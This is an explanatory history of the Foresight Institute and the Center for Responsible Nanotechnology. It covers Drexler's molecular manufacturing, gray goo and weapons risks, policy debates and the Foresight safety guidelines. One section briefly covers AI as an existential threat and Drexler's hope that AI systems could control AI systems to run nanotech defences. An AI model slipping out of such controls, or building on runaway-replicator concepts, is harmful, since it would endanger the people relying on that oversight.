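# The Foresight Institute and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology: Nanotechnology Risk Work and Its Passage into AI Risk

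## Molecular manufacturing and the dangers Drexler described in 1986

The engineer K. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit, in 1986. They wanted to prepare the public for molecular manufacturing, a proposed way of making products by placing molecules under programmed control. Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), a smaller group with the same concern, in December 2002. Molecular manufacturing still does not exist, but the two organizations wrote safety rules for it, lobbied governments about it and designed schemes to control it. They belong in the history of AI risk because the first AI risk organizations took on the same kind of task, governing a powerful technology before anyone had built it, partly with the same people and arguments. Drexler later researched AI risk at Oxford's Future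 of Humanity Institute, according to the EA Forum's biographical entry, *Eric Drexler*.

In a 1959 lecture, the physicist Richard Feynman asked what people could build if they could arrange atoms one by one as they wished. The Foresight Institute begins its history of the subject with that question. Drexler took up the question in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book for general readers that had appeared in Japanese, Spanish, Russian, Italian, French and Chinese by 2005. His technical treatment, *Nanosystems* (1992), grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT.

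Drexler held the two books to different standards of proof, and critics have often mistaken a fault in one for a fault in the other. He explained the difference in an interview with the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, which published its notes as *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015). One of the interviewers was Dario Amodei, now the head of the AI company Anthropic. In *Engines*, Drexler had tried to mark the limits of what future machines could make, after many generations of machines building better machines. In *Nanosystems*, he argued more conservatively that such manufacturing is possible in principle for a narrower range of materials and products. He calls this method exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physical law permits, whether or not anyone can yet build it. The economist Robin Hanson, in *My Critique Of Drexler*,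 rates *Nanosystems* as Drexler's best book. The feasibility of the technology remained in dispute long after both books were published.

### Two meanings of nanotechnology

Drexler wrote in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, in Times Higher Education, that he introduced the word "nanotechnology" in 1986 for Feynman's idea of tiny machines that make atomically precise products. A Japanese paper had used "nano-technology" in 1974, but in an entirely different sense, according to the Fourmilab website's review of Drexler's later work. The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative, begun in 2000, defines the word more broadly than Drexler did, by size, to cover nearly any work on matter at the scale of about 1 to 100 nanometres.

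By that definition, carbon nanotubes, folded DNA structures and scanning tunnelling microscopes all count as nanotechnology. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* distinguishes them from molecular manufacturing, which Drexler later called "atomically precise manufacturing", because none of them lets a user program the construction of large objects. A nanoparticle in a sunscreen may be toxic, but it cannot build anything, so evidence about its safety has no bearing on the dangers Drexler had in mind.

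### Assemblers, replicators and nanofactories

In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift through a solution and react when they happen to collide the right way. Drexler's assembler is a molecular machine with an arm that presses a reactive molecule against a chosen spot on a workpiece to form a bond there. If the reaction needs energy, the arm can supply it by mechanical force. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, notes that Drexler said in his book that assemblers could not build everything that could exist. He had also used the phrase "universal assembler" in one of its section headings, and some critics thought he was promising a device that could make anything.

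An assembler becomes a replicator when it can build a copy of itself. Drexler's replicator design, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes, has an onboard computer that reads stored instructions and controls the arm. A memory tape fills most of the interior and holds the instructions for building every part except the tape itself, which a separate device copies. Pores at one end let in fuel and raw material. The machine is autonomous because it carries its own instructions and needs only the right chemicals around it.

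Neither device alone is much use for making something the size of a car. Convergent assembly solves this by having small machines make small parts, which larger machines join into larger parts, and so on up to the finished product. Drexler's illustration, quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, is a car built from a thousand pieces, each built from a thousand smaller pieces, with only ten such levels between car and molecule. A one-tonne car contains something like 10²⁸ atoms, so nine levels, which allow for 10²⁷ pieces, would fall short, while ten allow for 10³⁰ and are enough.

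A nanofactory carries out this sequence inside a box. The example in *Nanosystems* makes an object of roughly a kilogram, about 20 centimetres across, in about an hour. Its working parts stay fixed in place, and it makes what a data file specifies, as a 3D printer does. In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, Phoenix (2003) assumed that a single nanoscale fabricator cannot build large products, and described a factory of many small fabricators that together could produce a second factory.

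Drexler gave Open Philanthropy an estimate of the speed. If molecular parts sit one nanometre apart on a conveyor moving at 10 centimetres per second, 100 million of them pass a given point each second. Reducing that by a factor of 100 to allow for the factory's other tasks still leaves each device performing a million operations per second. At that rate, a metre-scale factory could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds, given enough energy and cooling. So a nanofactory can also copy itself, but unlike the free-floating replicators that readers remembered from *Engines*, it cannot move through the natural environment and replicate there.

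### Sixty-nine billion machines in ten hours

The best-known calculation in *Engines of Creation* estimates how fast a replicator in a bottle of chemicals could copy itself. Drexler estimated that the machine, including its computer, would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, but assumed a billion to be conservative. An assembler arm that places a million atoms per second, about the rate at which the fastest enzymes process molecules, would finish a copy in 1,000 seconds. That is about 17 minutes, close to the time a bacterium needs to replicate under good conditions.

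If a machine copied itself every 1,000 seconds and each copy did the same, the population would double every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be 2³⁶, or 68,719,476,736, machines, which Drexler gave as "over 68 billion". If only the original machine made copies, it would make 36 in that time.

He added that the machines would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two. A rough calculation supports both figures. If the billion atoms are mostly carbon, one machine weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ grams, and the 69 billion machines together weigh just over a milligram. Reaching a tonne takes between 65 and 66 doublings, or about 18 hours, and reaching the mass of the Earth takes about 138, or 38 hours.

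An error in the assumed copying speed matters less than one might expect. If each copy took ten times as long, there would be only eight machines after ten hours, but there would still be 69 billion after a little more than four days. The process stops when supplies run out, and Drexler noted that the bottle would run dry long before the numbers became astronomical. The calculation therefore shows that replicators would very quickly use up whatever they can feed on, not that they would overrun the Earth. It leaves open what they can feed on.

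### Accidents, weapons and states

Drexler feared a replicator that could feed on the living world. In a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes, he wrote that artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the 1980s could crowd out real plants, and that tough artificial bacteria able to eat almost anything might reduce the biosphere to dust within days. People came to call this accident gray goo. The name was meant to convey that machines able to wipe out life need not be impressive or even interesting, since they would only have to spread better than living things do. Later authors calculated how fast such an event could happen and how much heat it would release.

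Drexler worried more about theft and deliberate abuse than about gray goo, although many readers came away with the opposite impression. He thought that whoever built the first assemblers could make them harmless rather easily. Living things carry elaborate machinery that helps them evolve, such as the machinery for producing sperm and egg cells, and an engineer can simply leave out anything of the kind. He thought theft and abuse were harder to prevent because the designer faces intelligent opponents. Drexler, Peterson and Gayle Pergamit kept this ranking in their 1991 sequel, *Unbounding the Future*. Its chapter on the subject, which is online as the Foresight Institute's *Safety Accidents and Abuse*, gives a clear yes to whether people of goodwill can use the technology without doing great harm, and "an apprehensive maybe" to whether anyone can keep the peace.

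The military danger comes from how quickly replicators double, since a country that can multiply its factories in hours can also multiply its weapons. In the past, a country could fall several years behind in technology and still keep a rough military balance, but Drexler thought that with swift replicators or advanced AI, a lag of a single day could be fatal. A rival that saw the breakthrough coming would have a reason to attack while it still could, and might especially fear a weapon made of programmable "germs".

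Even without an accident or a war, states could also turn the technology on their own people. Governments have always needed workers and soldiers, which gives even a tyrant some reason to keep a population alive. Drexler warned that totalitarian states with machines to do both jobs "might well discard most of the population".

### Why Drexler rejected a ban

Drexler spent much of chapter 12 of *Engines of Creation* arguing that nobody could avert these dangers by stopping the research. If individual scientists abstained, others would carry on, and a democracy that suppressed the work at home would hand the lead to a less scrupulous state. He thought a worldwide treaty was a better idea but would fail for two reasons. First, a treaty can define nuclear weapons because they need rare isotopes, but ordinary biochemistry leads to assemblers in small, profitable steps with no natural place to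 stop. Second, inspectors can find reactors and missiles but could not find a microscopic replicator in somebody's basement. Enforcing a ban by conquest would mean occupying nuclear-armed countries, then trusting the conqueror to hold back its own research and watch the whole world forever.

The verification problem is the stronger of the two reasons, because treaties often set arbitrary limits on things that vary continuously, and those limits can work if the parties can detect violations. Drexler still wanted activists to press for delaying particular threats while defences caught up, and he thought the right kind of international agreements would help.

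Drexler proposed a series of measures instead of a ban, to be carried out by the "leading force," his term for whoever developed assemblers first. The leading force would first give the world limited assemblers, which would make only what their makers had programmed them to make and copy themselves a fixed number of times or not at all. These would provide people with cheap houses and computers, leaving them less reason to develop their own assemblers.

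Researchers would still need assemblers that they could program freely. Drexler imagined a sealed assembler laboratory for them, a device the size of a thumb that plugs into a computer. The work space at its centre is no wider than a human hair but holds millions of assemblers. The layers around it are, from the inside out, sensors, a strong inner shell, a demolition charge of metal and oxidizer, thermal insulation, a thick shell of diamond composite and more sensors. Puncturing either sensor layer sets off the charge, which heats the contents past the melting point of any known substance, while the diamond shell contains the blast. Users could build anything inside, even a voracious replicator, but only information would come out.

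That last feature is also the weak point, because a design for a dangerous replicator is information. The design does no harm as long as nobody outside has a freely programmable assembler, so the sealed laboratory protects the world only while the leading force keeps its monopoly. Drexler did not expect the monopoly to last. He suggested that the leading force destroy the records of how it had made the first crude assemblers, but he called all these measures delaying tactics that would allow time for something permanent.

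### Active shields and the democracies' lead

Drexler's permanent measure was the active shield, an automated defence made of nanomachines that would seek out and disable dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells fight bacteria. Engineers and hobbyists would develop it through contests in sealed laboratories, pitting new threats against new defences, and would later test the best systems in Earth-like environments in space. Drexler also used the term more broadly for any automated system that protects without threatening. His example was a space-based defence that fires only at massed flights of missiles and cannot tell whose missiles they are, so neither side could use it to attack the other.

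Nobody could describe the threats or the shields in 1986, so Drexler had to argue indirectly that shields would work. He cited immune systems, which hold off viruses and bacteria, and police forces, which hold off criminals. In each case attacker and defender are built from similar parts, so the attacker has no inherent advantage, while the defender has prepared positions and the resources of a whole body or society. Drexler conceded that such defences have often failed, which weakens his argument more than he acknowledged. When an immune system fails, one animal dies and the species survives, but a shield against gray goo might have to work every time.

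Drexler's second argument was that the shield would never face an equal, because the leading force would probably use its strength to stop any opponent from catching up. The shield would then have to deal only with what people could build in secret. This is hard to reconcile with the next chapter, where he wanted the cooperating democracies to hold the lead without threatening any government's control over its own territory. A power that prevents every rival from acquiring the decisive technology threatens those rivals, even if it acts with restraint. Drexler's answer was that the institutions in charge should be open to inspection, bound to fixed purposes, and willing to offer the Soviet Union a role.

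The physicist Mark Gubrud attacked the strategy in a paper for one of Foresight's own conferences. He argued that relying on one side's strength to keep the peace puts the world on course for another world war. One alternative was international regimes that combine arms control, verification and limits on military forces, but these would require unprecedented cooperation and restraint, and would be prone to collapse if nations kept threatening each other with force. He concluded that assemblers would eventually require an integrated international security system. In 1986, Drexler had considered joint development with the Soviet bloc and judged it more practical than it sounded, since engineers on both sides shared a technical language and a common project would give them something to build. He rejected it as a complete solution because two equally armed powers with no shield would be like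 two gunmen with weapons drawn. By 2015 he had moved somewhat closer to Gubrud's view, telling Open Philanthropy that countries would do well to develop the technology cooperatively and openly.

### Artificial intelligence in *Engines of Creation*

Drexler discussed AI alongside assemblers throughout the book, and he applied much of what he wrote about bans and races to both. He observed that ordinary computing leads to AI in small steps and that software is even harder for inspectors to detect than microscopic machines. He separated technical AI, which would handle engineering problems, from social AI, which would deal with people, and expected technical AI to matter a great deal even if it never held a conversation. As evidence that machines could already do a little design work, he cited EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had evolved winning fleets for a war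 game.

Drexler extrapolated to automated engineering systems that would work a million times faster than human engineers. Assemblers would provide the hardware for fast AI, and fast AI would design better assemblers, so an advance in either could bring on the other. He listed thinking machines alongside replicators as a basic threat to human life, arguing that machines were improving much faster than people and seemed likely to surpass them within a few decades.

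The plan for active shields depended on the same systems. Drexler hoped that the leading force would run its automated engineers for a year and produce a defence against every physically possible replicator, which human designers at human speed could hardly promise. The world's safety from nanotechnology would then depend on a very powerful AI doing what its owners wanted. On this point, his discussion of shields offers only the analogy that ideas keep other ideas in check and institutions restrain other institutions, which he took to suggest "that AI systems can control AI systems". He did not explain there how anyone would come to trust the controlling systems.

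## Foresight from its founding to the late 1990s

James Bennett, who also co-founded the American Rocket Company, founded Foresight with Drexler and Peterson. Many of its first members came from the L5 Society, which had campaigned since 1975 for settlements in space, and they wanted a smaller group focused on nanotechnology. They already had practice in arguing for a technology that existed only in calculations and drawings. Keith Henson, a founder of the L5 Society, claimed in *MegaScale Engineering and Nanotechnology* (1989) that he had started thinking about the consequences of nanotechnology about five years before most of his readers.

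Foresight was small at first. The masthead of *Foresight Update No 4* (1988) lists three directors: Drexler (president), Peterson (secretary-treasurer) and Bennett. Foresight's four advisors included the AI researcher Marvin Minsky and Arthur Kantrowitz, a Dartmouth engineering professor who had chaired the L5 Society for years.

Drexler argued that a ban on nanotechnology would fail, so Foresight set out to influence who developed it, how openly they worked and how well the public understood it. According to *Part I* of the Foresight Institute's own history, Drexler expected people both to believe fantasies that physical law rules out and to dismiss real possibilities because they did not want to face the consequences. He thought that better methods of debate could catch both mistakes.

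### Fact forums and bets

The fact forum, better known as the science court, was Kantrowitz's idea. Two sides in a technical dispute agree on a jury whose members understand the science but have no stake in the outcome. Each side presents its case and submits to cross-examination. The jury then summarizes, as specifically as it can, what the two sides agree on, but makes no policy recommendation. A forum on saccharin, for instance, would report on the sweetener's effects and leave politicians to decide whether to ban it. An advocate who refused to take part would lose credibility, so the procedure might have some force even without legal power.

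Robin Hanson, who was working on artificial intelligence at NASA's Ames Research Center, doubted that this was the best method, and Foresight printed his objections in its newsletter in 1990. He argued that cross-examination gives people a reason to avoid looking silly rather than to get the truth out, and that it favours whoever talks best. On some questions there may also be hardly anyone who is both knowledgeable and impartial. That was probably a serious problem for molecular manufacturing, since few people had studied it closely in 1990 and many of those were enthusiasts.

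Hanson proposed betting markets instead. Policymakers would write a precise claim, decide how to pick judges and let anyone bet. His sample claim was that by 2005 there would be a device, built to atomic specifications and smaller than a cubic millimetre, that could run ordinary computer programs and copy itself within a year from a bath of small molecules. Judges would settle the bets in 2010. People who bet against this claim would have won. If a ticket that pays a dollar when the claim comes true sells for 20 cents, the price implies a chance of about 20 per cent, and anyone who thinks that figure is wrong can make money by correcting it. Hanson conceded that long waits make such bets unattractive, and that only Britain seemed to allow them.

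### Hypertext publishing and Crit

Readers of a printed article cannot tell from the page whether someone has since refuted it. Drexler wanted a public network of linked documents in which every link would work in both directions, so that anyone reading a claim would also find the criticism linked to it. Breeden, summarizing Drexler's paper on the subject, lists further requirements: comments attached to single sentences, a way to charge for use and pay royalties, and automatic filters that pick out the links worth following. Each reader would set their own filters, without which a good rebuttal could be lost among hundreds of bad ones.

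Foresight had considered paying for such a system as a last resort. Then in 1988 Autodesk, the company behind the AutoCAD drafting software, agreed to buy 80 per cent of Xanadu, a long-running hypertext project kept going by volunteers. Foresight's newsletter reported that the account of hypertext in *Engines of Creation* had helped persuade the company. Xanadu's developers missed their target of releasing a first product within 18 months, and Autodesk later abandoned the project. Miller (1994), in *The Open Society and Its Media*, still described working software with links, a record of each document's versions and filtering by reputation. By then, however, the World Wide Web was spreading, and its links ran in only one direction.

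According to the Foresight Institute's *Part I*, Drexler called in June 1995 for additions to the Web that would make it suitable for public technical debate. Crit was an attempt to provide these additions. At a Foresight Institute conference session, Ka-Ping Yee of the University of Waterloo presented CritLink, a program for annotating any Web page, and Peter McCluskey presented CritMail, which did something similar for email discussion archives.

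CritLink let readers request a web page through the Crit server, which fetched the page, inserted a marker wherever somebody had commented, and passed it on. Commenters did not need the page owner's permission, so a critic could attach a rebuttal to an opponent's article. However, only people who came through Crit saw the comments. Foresight used the system on its own material by inviting readers of the web edition of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986), to comment through Crit and to see what others had written.

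Foresight believed it had already seen web debate work. In April 1996, Scientific American published an article about Foresight's fourth technical conference. The article questioned work on molecular nanotechnology but, in Foresight's view, offered no technical criticism of it. Foresight replied on its website, and a long exchange followed. The magazine later printed four letters, three of them critical of the article. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Debate with Scientific American* (1996) presented the outcome as an example of the effect Drexler's hypertext paper had described.

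The example is weak because Foresight was a party to the dispute and also ran the site that collected the exchange, with no neutral jury or reader-set filter involved. The Web let Foresight publish a reply without an editor's permission, which is useful to anyone who feels the press has treated them unfairly, whether or not they are right.

### The scenarios in *Unbounding the Future*

*Unbounding the Future* (1991), the sequel by Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit, contains the most developed example of Foresight's early policy reasoning. One chapter, which the Foresight Institute keeps online, describes a baseline and four scenarios. It presents the scenarios as imaginable worlds, and explicitly not as predictions, to help readers judge which events are more likely and how present choices might matter.

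The baseline scenario, "Ordinary Expectations", is the future that newspapers and respected analysts assumed in 1991. Technology barely changes for fifty years, and pollution and scarce resources eventually halt growth. In the other scenarios, somebody develops primitive assemblers in a world like this, perhaps within ten to twenty years, and people respond in different ways.

At one extreme, everybody welcomes the technology, including environmentalists, industrialists and health campaigners, and hobbyists build assemblers in their workshops. Then a military research group with "more cleverness than sense" builds a replicator that eats everything. The authors call this scenario absurd, partly because people had already published warnings and free societies argue about every major new technology.

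They give more attention to the opposite case, in which campaigners persuade the public that nanotechnology is almost purely a weapon. Disarmament groups, threatened industries and trade unions join the campaign, and the democracies pass laws against nanotechnology. Open research stops, but governments cannot be sure that their rivals have stopped, so they set up secret programs. Extremists start their own projects, because a published design for a primitive assembler leaves them mainly with design problems, which they can work on with ordinary computers. Years later, destruction comes from somewhere beyond democratic control.

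The paper supports this with the history of nuclear weapons. The ability to build them spread from one country to two in 49 months, and to three more in the next fifteen years, even though each bomb needs large quantities of exotic material. Chemistry needs no such material, and a high-school student had already built a scanning tunnelling microscope for a science fair. But the paper's nuclear count stops in the mid-1960s. Only four more countries have acquired and kept nuclear weapons since then, far fewer than many people feared at the time, so the full record is also evidence that controls can slow the spread of a technology. The contrast in materials is the stronger part of the argument, and Drexler had already drawn it in 1986.

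In another scenario, nobody bans anything, but trade disputes have soured relations among the democracies. An isolated Japan builds the first molecular manipulator and keeps its methods secret. Europe follows, also in secret, and the US Department of Defense funds an American version a year later. Military planners find more and more ways for the leading country to disarm the others safely, while defences are possible in principle but would not be ready in time. None of the countries is especially hostile, yet each has to plan for what the others could do. The scenario breaks off in mid-sentence, with negotiators and weapons developers still racing and neither ahead.

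The hopeful scenario differs mainly in what happens before the breakthrough. The democracies still trade and do research together, so scientists publish their results, and the classified programs fall behind because secrecy slows them down. Joint research also lets the democracies inspect one another's work. They tighten export controls to keep critical technology from the remaining dictatorships.

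If published methods and thousands of trained chemists make a ban hopeless, as in the ban scenario, it is hard to see how export controls could keep the same methods from a dictatorship. The paper admits that the controls are imperfect, and its defenders could reply that they only need to preserve a lead, while a ban has to work everywhere and indefinitely. That is fair, but the lead would still run out eventually, as Drexler had accepted in 1986.

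The paper was right to give so much weight to the state of international relations before a breakthrough, because distrust is much harder to repair once a race has started. But its range of scenarios was too narrow. All four begin with working assemblers, and none deals with what Foresight faced over the next twenty years, when assemblers did not arrive and other scientists took over the word "nanotechnology" for different work.

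### Newsletters, hearings and conferences

Most of Foresight's daily work was routine. It published a newsletter, *Foresight Update*, which also circulated on an internet discussion group moderated by the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall. In a 1988 issue, Foresight asked members to check whether their libraries had indexed *Engines of Creation* under "nanotechnology" and, if not, to ask the librarian to correct the entry.

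Foresight was careful about how influential people learned of nanotechnology. It preferred scientists to learn about it from technical sources rather than the media, and it asked members to phone the office for advice before approaching scientists or officials. In 1990, Congressman Bill Green asked three federal research agencies for their views on the subject. A laboratory head at the National Cancer Institute thought Drexler's calculations deserved serious consideration. A director at the National Science Foundation considered the subject, apart from its medical applications, suitable for the foundation's funding. A spokesman for the Environmental Protection Agency saw no direct connection to the agency's work. In June 1992, Drexler testified before a Senate subcommittee under Al Gore at a hearing on technologies for a sustainable world.

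The first conference was held in a Palo Alto hotel in October 1989, after an earthquake ten days earlier forced it out of Stanford. The Foresight Institute's *1989* reports 150 invited participants from three continents. A DuPont researcher presented a protein designed from scratch, and an IBM researcher demonstrated how to pin single molecules to a surface. The program also covered the technology's consequences. Ralph Merkle spoke on controlling self-replicating systems, Kantrowitz argued against classifying the research, and the political scientist Lester Milbrath asked whether society would be wise enough to use the technology responsibly.

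Foresight held further conferences every year or two. Stanford's materials science department and a University of Tokyo research centre co-sponsored Foresight's *Nanotechnology Conference* (1991). By 1998 Foresight had decided that meeting every other year was not enough to keep up with the field, as the Molecular Manufacturing Shortcut Group (1998), a chapter of the National Space Society, told its members.

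In 1991 Foresight set up two sister organizations with money from Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing conducted and funded research, while Foresight remained responsible for education, according to the Live Forever Club's *Institute for Molecular Manufacturing (IMM)*. Bennett became president of the second organization, the Center for Constitutional Issues in Technology. Foresight also relied on Senior Associates, members who pledged five years of support and attended private gatherings in return. Vetter (1994), in *10/21/94 Foresight Gathering*, counted more than 70 of them at one meeting.

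### The Feynman Prizes

Participants at the 1992 conference suggested a prize for research leading toward molecular nanotechnology, and Foresight awarded the first one a year later. Charles Musgrave, a doctoral student at Caltech, received $5,000 for modelling a hydrogen abstraction tool, a molecular tip that pulls a single hydrogen atom off a surface, leaving a reactive spot where a machine could attach something else. Foresight told applicants that the judges, who included Drexler, would give special consideration to work leading clearly toward a general-purpose assembler.

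The 1995 prize went to Nadrian Seeman of New York University, who had built cubes and more complex shapes out of DNA. From 1997, Foresight gave separate annual prizes for theory and experiment. In 1996 it had also announced a $250,000 Feynman Grand Prize, still unclaimed two decades later, for the first team to build a working nanoscale robotic arm and a nanoscale computing device, both meeting set specifications.

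These prizes let Foresight honour careful laboratory work, including work by chemists who did not share Drexler's larger vision. None of the prizes was for safety, although Foresight took accidents and weapons very seriously. It might also have offered money for a design that could not replicate outside a factory, or for a way to detect replicators that could.

### Promoting a technology and warning about it

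The Foresight Institute says it was founded on a vision of technologies that would bring both great opportunities and great dangers. Outsiders did not always notice its concern with the dangers. Frauenfelder wrote in *Foresight Institute*, a short profile for a web directory, that the institute's purpose was to "promote and develop nanomachines" for the good of humanity and the planet.

Some of Foresight's own projects encouraged that reading. Its 1988 newsletter proposed the BioArchive, a scheme to freeze tissue from endangered species so that later nanotechnology could restore them. The proposal had a serious conservation purpose, and Foresight said it would also show off the technology's lifesaving potential and build an alliance with politically powerful environmental groups. The Grand Prize was more directly connected to development, since one of its two donors, James Von Ehr, had founded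 Zyvex, a company that set out to build Drexler's assembler.

Many scientists objected to both the promises and the warnings. Steven Block, a Stanford biophysicist, thought that science fiction had too much influence on Drexler and the futurists around Foresight, and he wanted researchers to keep their distance from what he called the "giggle factor". *Whole Earth Review* introduced Garfinkel's *Nanotechnology Critique* (1990) with the complaint that people had debated the technology's consequences as though it were inevitable, while nobody had publicly asked whether it could work. Foresight's ties to cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, added to the skepticism. Merkle was a director of a cryonics organization, and Drexler was one of its scientific advisors.

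Foresight later conceded in its own history that the gray goo passages in *Engines of Creation* kept many scientists from taking Drexler seriously, because they did not want to be blamed for dangers they considered impossible or to have people expect miracle machines they could not see how to build. Drexler continued to defend the feasibility of his ideas. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) reports that he said at the November 1998 conference that he had asked for technical criticisms and had yet to find one that held up.

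Another objection is that promoting nanotechnology might bring the danger closer. Foresight answered that competition would produce the technology regardless, so it was better for open and cooperative researchers to develop it first. Drexler added in *Molecular Manufacturing and Technology Policy*, an abstract for the same 1998 conference, that governments already base long-range decisions on some picture of future technology, often an unexamined assumption that little will change. On that view, telling people about molecular manufacturing is part of preparing them for it.

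This answer works only if promotion changes who develops the technology more than how soon they do, and Foresight's promotion did not always fit that condition. Drexler opened the 1989 conference by warning that the United States must join in or risk being left behind. Two years later, *Unbounding the Future*, which he co-wrote, described national rivalry over the technology as a road to war. Warning a government about falling behind is an effective way to get its attention, but it also gives that government a reason to race.

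Foresight did much more to interest scientists in the nanoscale than to bring assemblers closer. The 1998 conference drew about 300 people, more than 120 of them from universities and government laboratories, and most of the prominent speakers worked on subjects such as carbon nanotubes and molecular wires. The chemist Richard Smalley told MIT Technology Review that Drexler's books had had "a tremendous effect on the field", and that Drexler was now "almost a bystander" at the meetings. The talks had also moved away from policy and social consequences toward results testable in a laboratory. Foresight began drafting safety rules for molecular nanotechnology only in 1999, thirteen years after its founding.

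## The Foresight Guidelines, 1999 to 2006

Twelve people met in Monterey, California, from 19 to 21 February 1999 to write safety rules for molecular manufacturing. Foresight and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing sponsored the workshop. All three of Foresight's founders took part, as did Ralph Merkle, the law professor Glenn Reynolds, and Neil Jacobstein of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, who became the main author of the later versions of the rules. The others were Greg Burch, Tanya Jones, Mark Miller, Ed Niehaus, Pat Parker and Philippe Van Nedervelde.

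They could draw on earlier work. In the safety chapter of *Unbounding the Future*, Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit discussed an omnivorous replicator held in check by a few safety devices. They compared it to a house wired with dynamite, with a safety catch on the trigger, and said that if the house blew up, whoever installed the dynamite would be at fault. They proposed a rule against building any replicator that can use an abundant natural compound as fuel. Merkle had argued at the 1989 conference that such a rule would be little burden to engineers. Bacteria have to make all twenty amino acids because they live in a hostile world, but a machine in a factory can be supplied with parts, and the ability to forage would only make it slower and more wasteful.

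The group circulated its draft within Foresight during 1999, and Merkle attached a copy to his testimony to Congress that June. Members were still debating whether it was ready for the public when the computer scientist Bill Joy warned of self-replicating technologies in Wired in April 2000. Foresight invited Joy to its next workshop on the draft, where he suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. Jacobstein incorporated comments from Joy and others, and in June 2000 Foresight put version 3.7 on the web, where readers could annotate it using Crit.

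### The recombinant DNA precedent

The drafters modelled the guidelines on the rules that American biologists had accepted for recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, recounts the history of those rules. In the early 1970s, the biologist Paul Berg was working with tumour viruses and the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Some scientists feared that this could produce an infectious cancer, and Berg agreed to wait. In 1974 a group of scientists called for a halt to certain experiments, and most laboratories complied until biologists met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to work out safety rules. A year later the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency for medical research, issued rules based on the Asilomar ones and made them binding on the work it funded.

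The biologists relied on both physical containment (keeping organisms inside the laboratory) and biological containment (working with organisms that could not survive outside it). Foresight's drafters applied biological containment to machines almost unchanged. The NIH later relaxed its rules as the early fears proved exaggerated. Companies that took no NIH money still submitted their experiments for review, and Reynolds considered the arrangement the most successful control of a technology in the twentieth century.

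James Lewis (2009), who had posted one version of the Guidelines on Foresight's website, pointed out a serious weakness in the analogy. In 1975 biologists could already do the experiments they were regulating and needed to show that they could do them safely. Self-replicating nanotechnology was a proposal that most scientists doubted, and nobody's work for the next decade depended on rules for stopping replicators from escaping.

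The biologists could also check whether a weakened strain of bacteria survived outside the laboratory, and loosen their rules if it did not. Foresight's drafters had no machine to test, so they had to reason from designs on paper and could not learn from experience which rules were too strict.

Another difference was that a biologist who broke the NIH rules could lose a grant. Version 3.7 of the Foresight Guidelines proposes that people who refuse to follow responsible guidelines should, "if possible", lose access to intellectual property, technology and markets, but neither sponsor of the workshop controlled any of these.

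Lewis also thought Asilomar had been too narrow to guide work on social questions. The biologists there dealt with laboratory safety, and nobody set up a parallel process for the public's wider concerns, so genetically modified food and embryonic stem cells later ran into political trouble one at a time. Reynolds conceded that successful self-regulation had minimized public discussion of modified crops, which let opponents take the initiative. The Foresight Guidelines did discuss poverty, treaties and the environment, though mostly in the preamble.

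### The rules of June 2000

The guidelines' main rule was that artificial replicators must not be capable of replicating in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Its goal was to rule out gray goo, and more specific rules covered the method. Drexler had written in 1986 (quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*) that assemblers need materials, energy and instructions to copy themselves. A designer can therefore prevent runaway replication by ensuring that only people can supply at least one of the three.

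One way is to make the replicator depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin", a substance not found in nature that it needs to copy itself. An escaped machine then stops copying itself when its supply runs out. The rule does not stop somebody who deliberately makes the vitamin or redesigns the machine to use a natural substitute.

Rationing the vitamin would not help much either. In one design in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, each copy needs only about a dozen vitamin molecules. If the vitamin has a molecular weight of around 500, one gram is enough for roughly 10²⁰ copies. Nobody could keep track of such small amounts, so the protection comes from the vitamin's absence from rivers and soil.

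The Foresight Guidelines also recommended making devices depend on instructions broadcast from outside. Drexler's 1986 replicator carried its own computer and memory tape. By 1992 Merkle had moved the computer out of the assembler. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes him calling the resulting machines "gutless wonders" that can barely follow an instruction such as moving an arm one nanometre to the left. A single large computer sends the same simple instructions to all of them at once, for instance as pressure pulses in the surrounding fluid. The machines build a second set of machines step by step without holding a description of what they are building. Living cells do something similar, since the nucleus sends chemical messages to as many as ten million protein-making ribosomes.

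An assembler that escapes from the tank receives no instructions and does nothing, and the operators can stop all the others by switching off the transmitter. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* notes that broadcasting also makes the assembler smaller, simpler and quicker to switch to a new product. These advantages are probably the best feature of the rule, because they give engineers reasons to follow it besides safety. But whoever controls the transmitter controls every assembler receiving its signal, and a careless or hostile operator who took it over could use the same assemblers to build weapons.

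The Foresight Guidelines say that a replicator carrying its own blueprint should encrypt it so that any copying error scrambles it, to prevent evolution. Natural selection needs small errors that leave a working organism slightly different from its parent, so that useful differences can build up over generations. With a suitable cipher, changing one symbol in the stored blueprint turns the decoded version into nonsense, and the machine that inherits it cannot build anything. Some ciphers don't provide this protection, because one altered bit stays one altered bit after decoding.

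Encryption does not prevent faulty parts in a machine built from a correct blueprint, and it preserves a design that was dangerous from the start. Mechanical replicators may also face little risk of the evolution that encryption is meant to prevent. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports Drexler's conclusion that building a molecular machine able to evolve would be "a distinct and challenging goal" in its own right. The mathematician John von Neumann designed his theoretical self-reproducing machines to tolerate some mutations because he wanted to know how machines could become more complex, but an engineer who only wants copies can leave that tolerance out.

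A separate rule called for encrypted instructions to discourage piracy and uncontrolled spread. The physicist Freeman Dyson found this the most interesting idea in the document. Living cells constantly fight viruses that can take over their machinery, and Dyson wondered whether any cells had evolved encryption.

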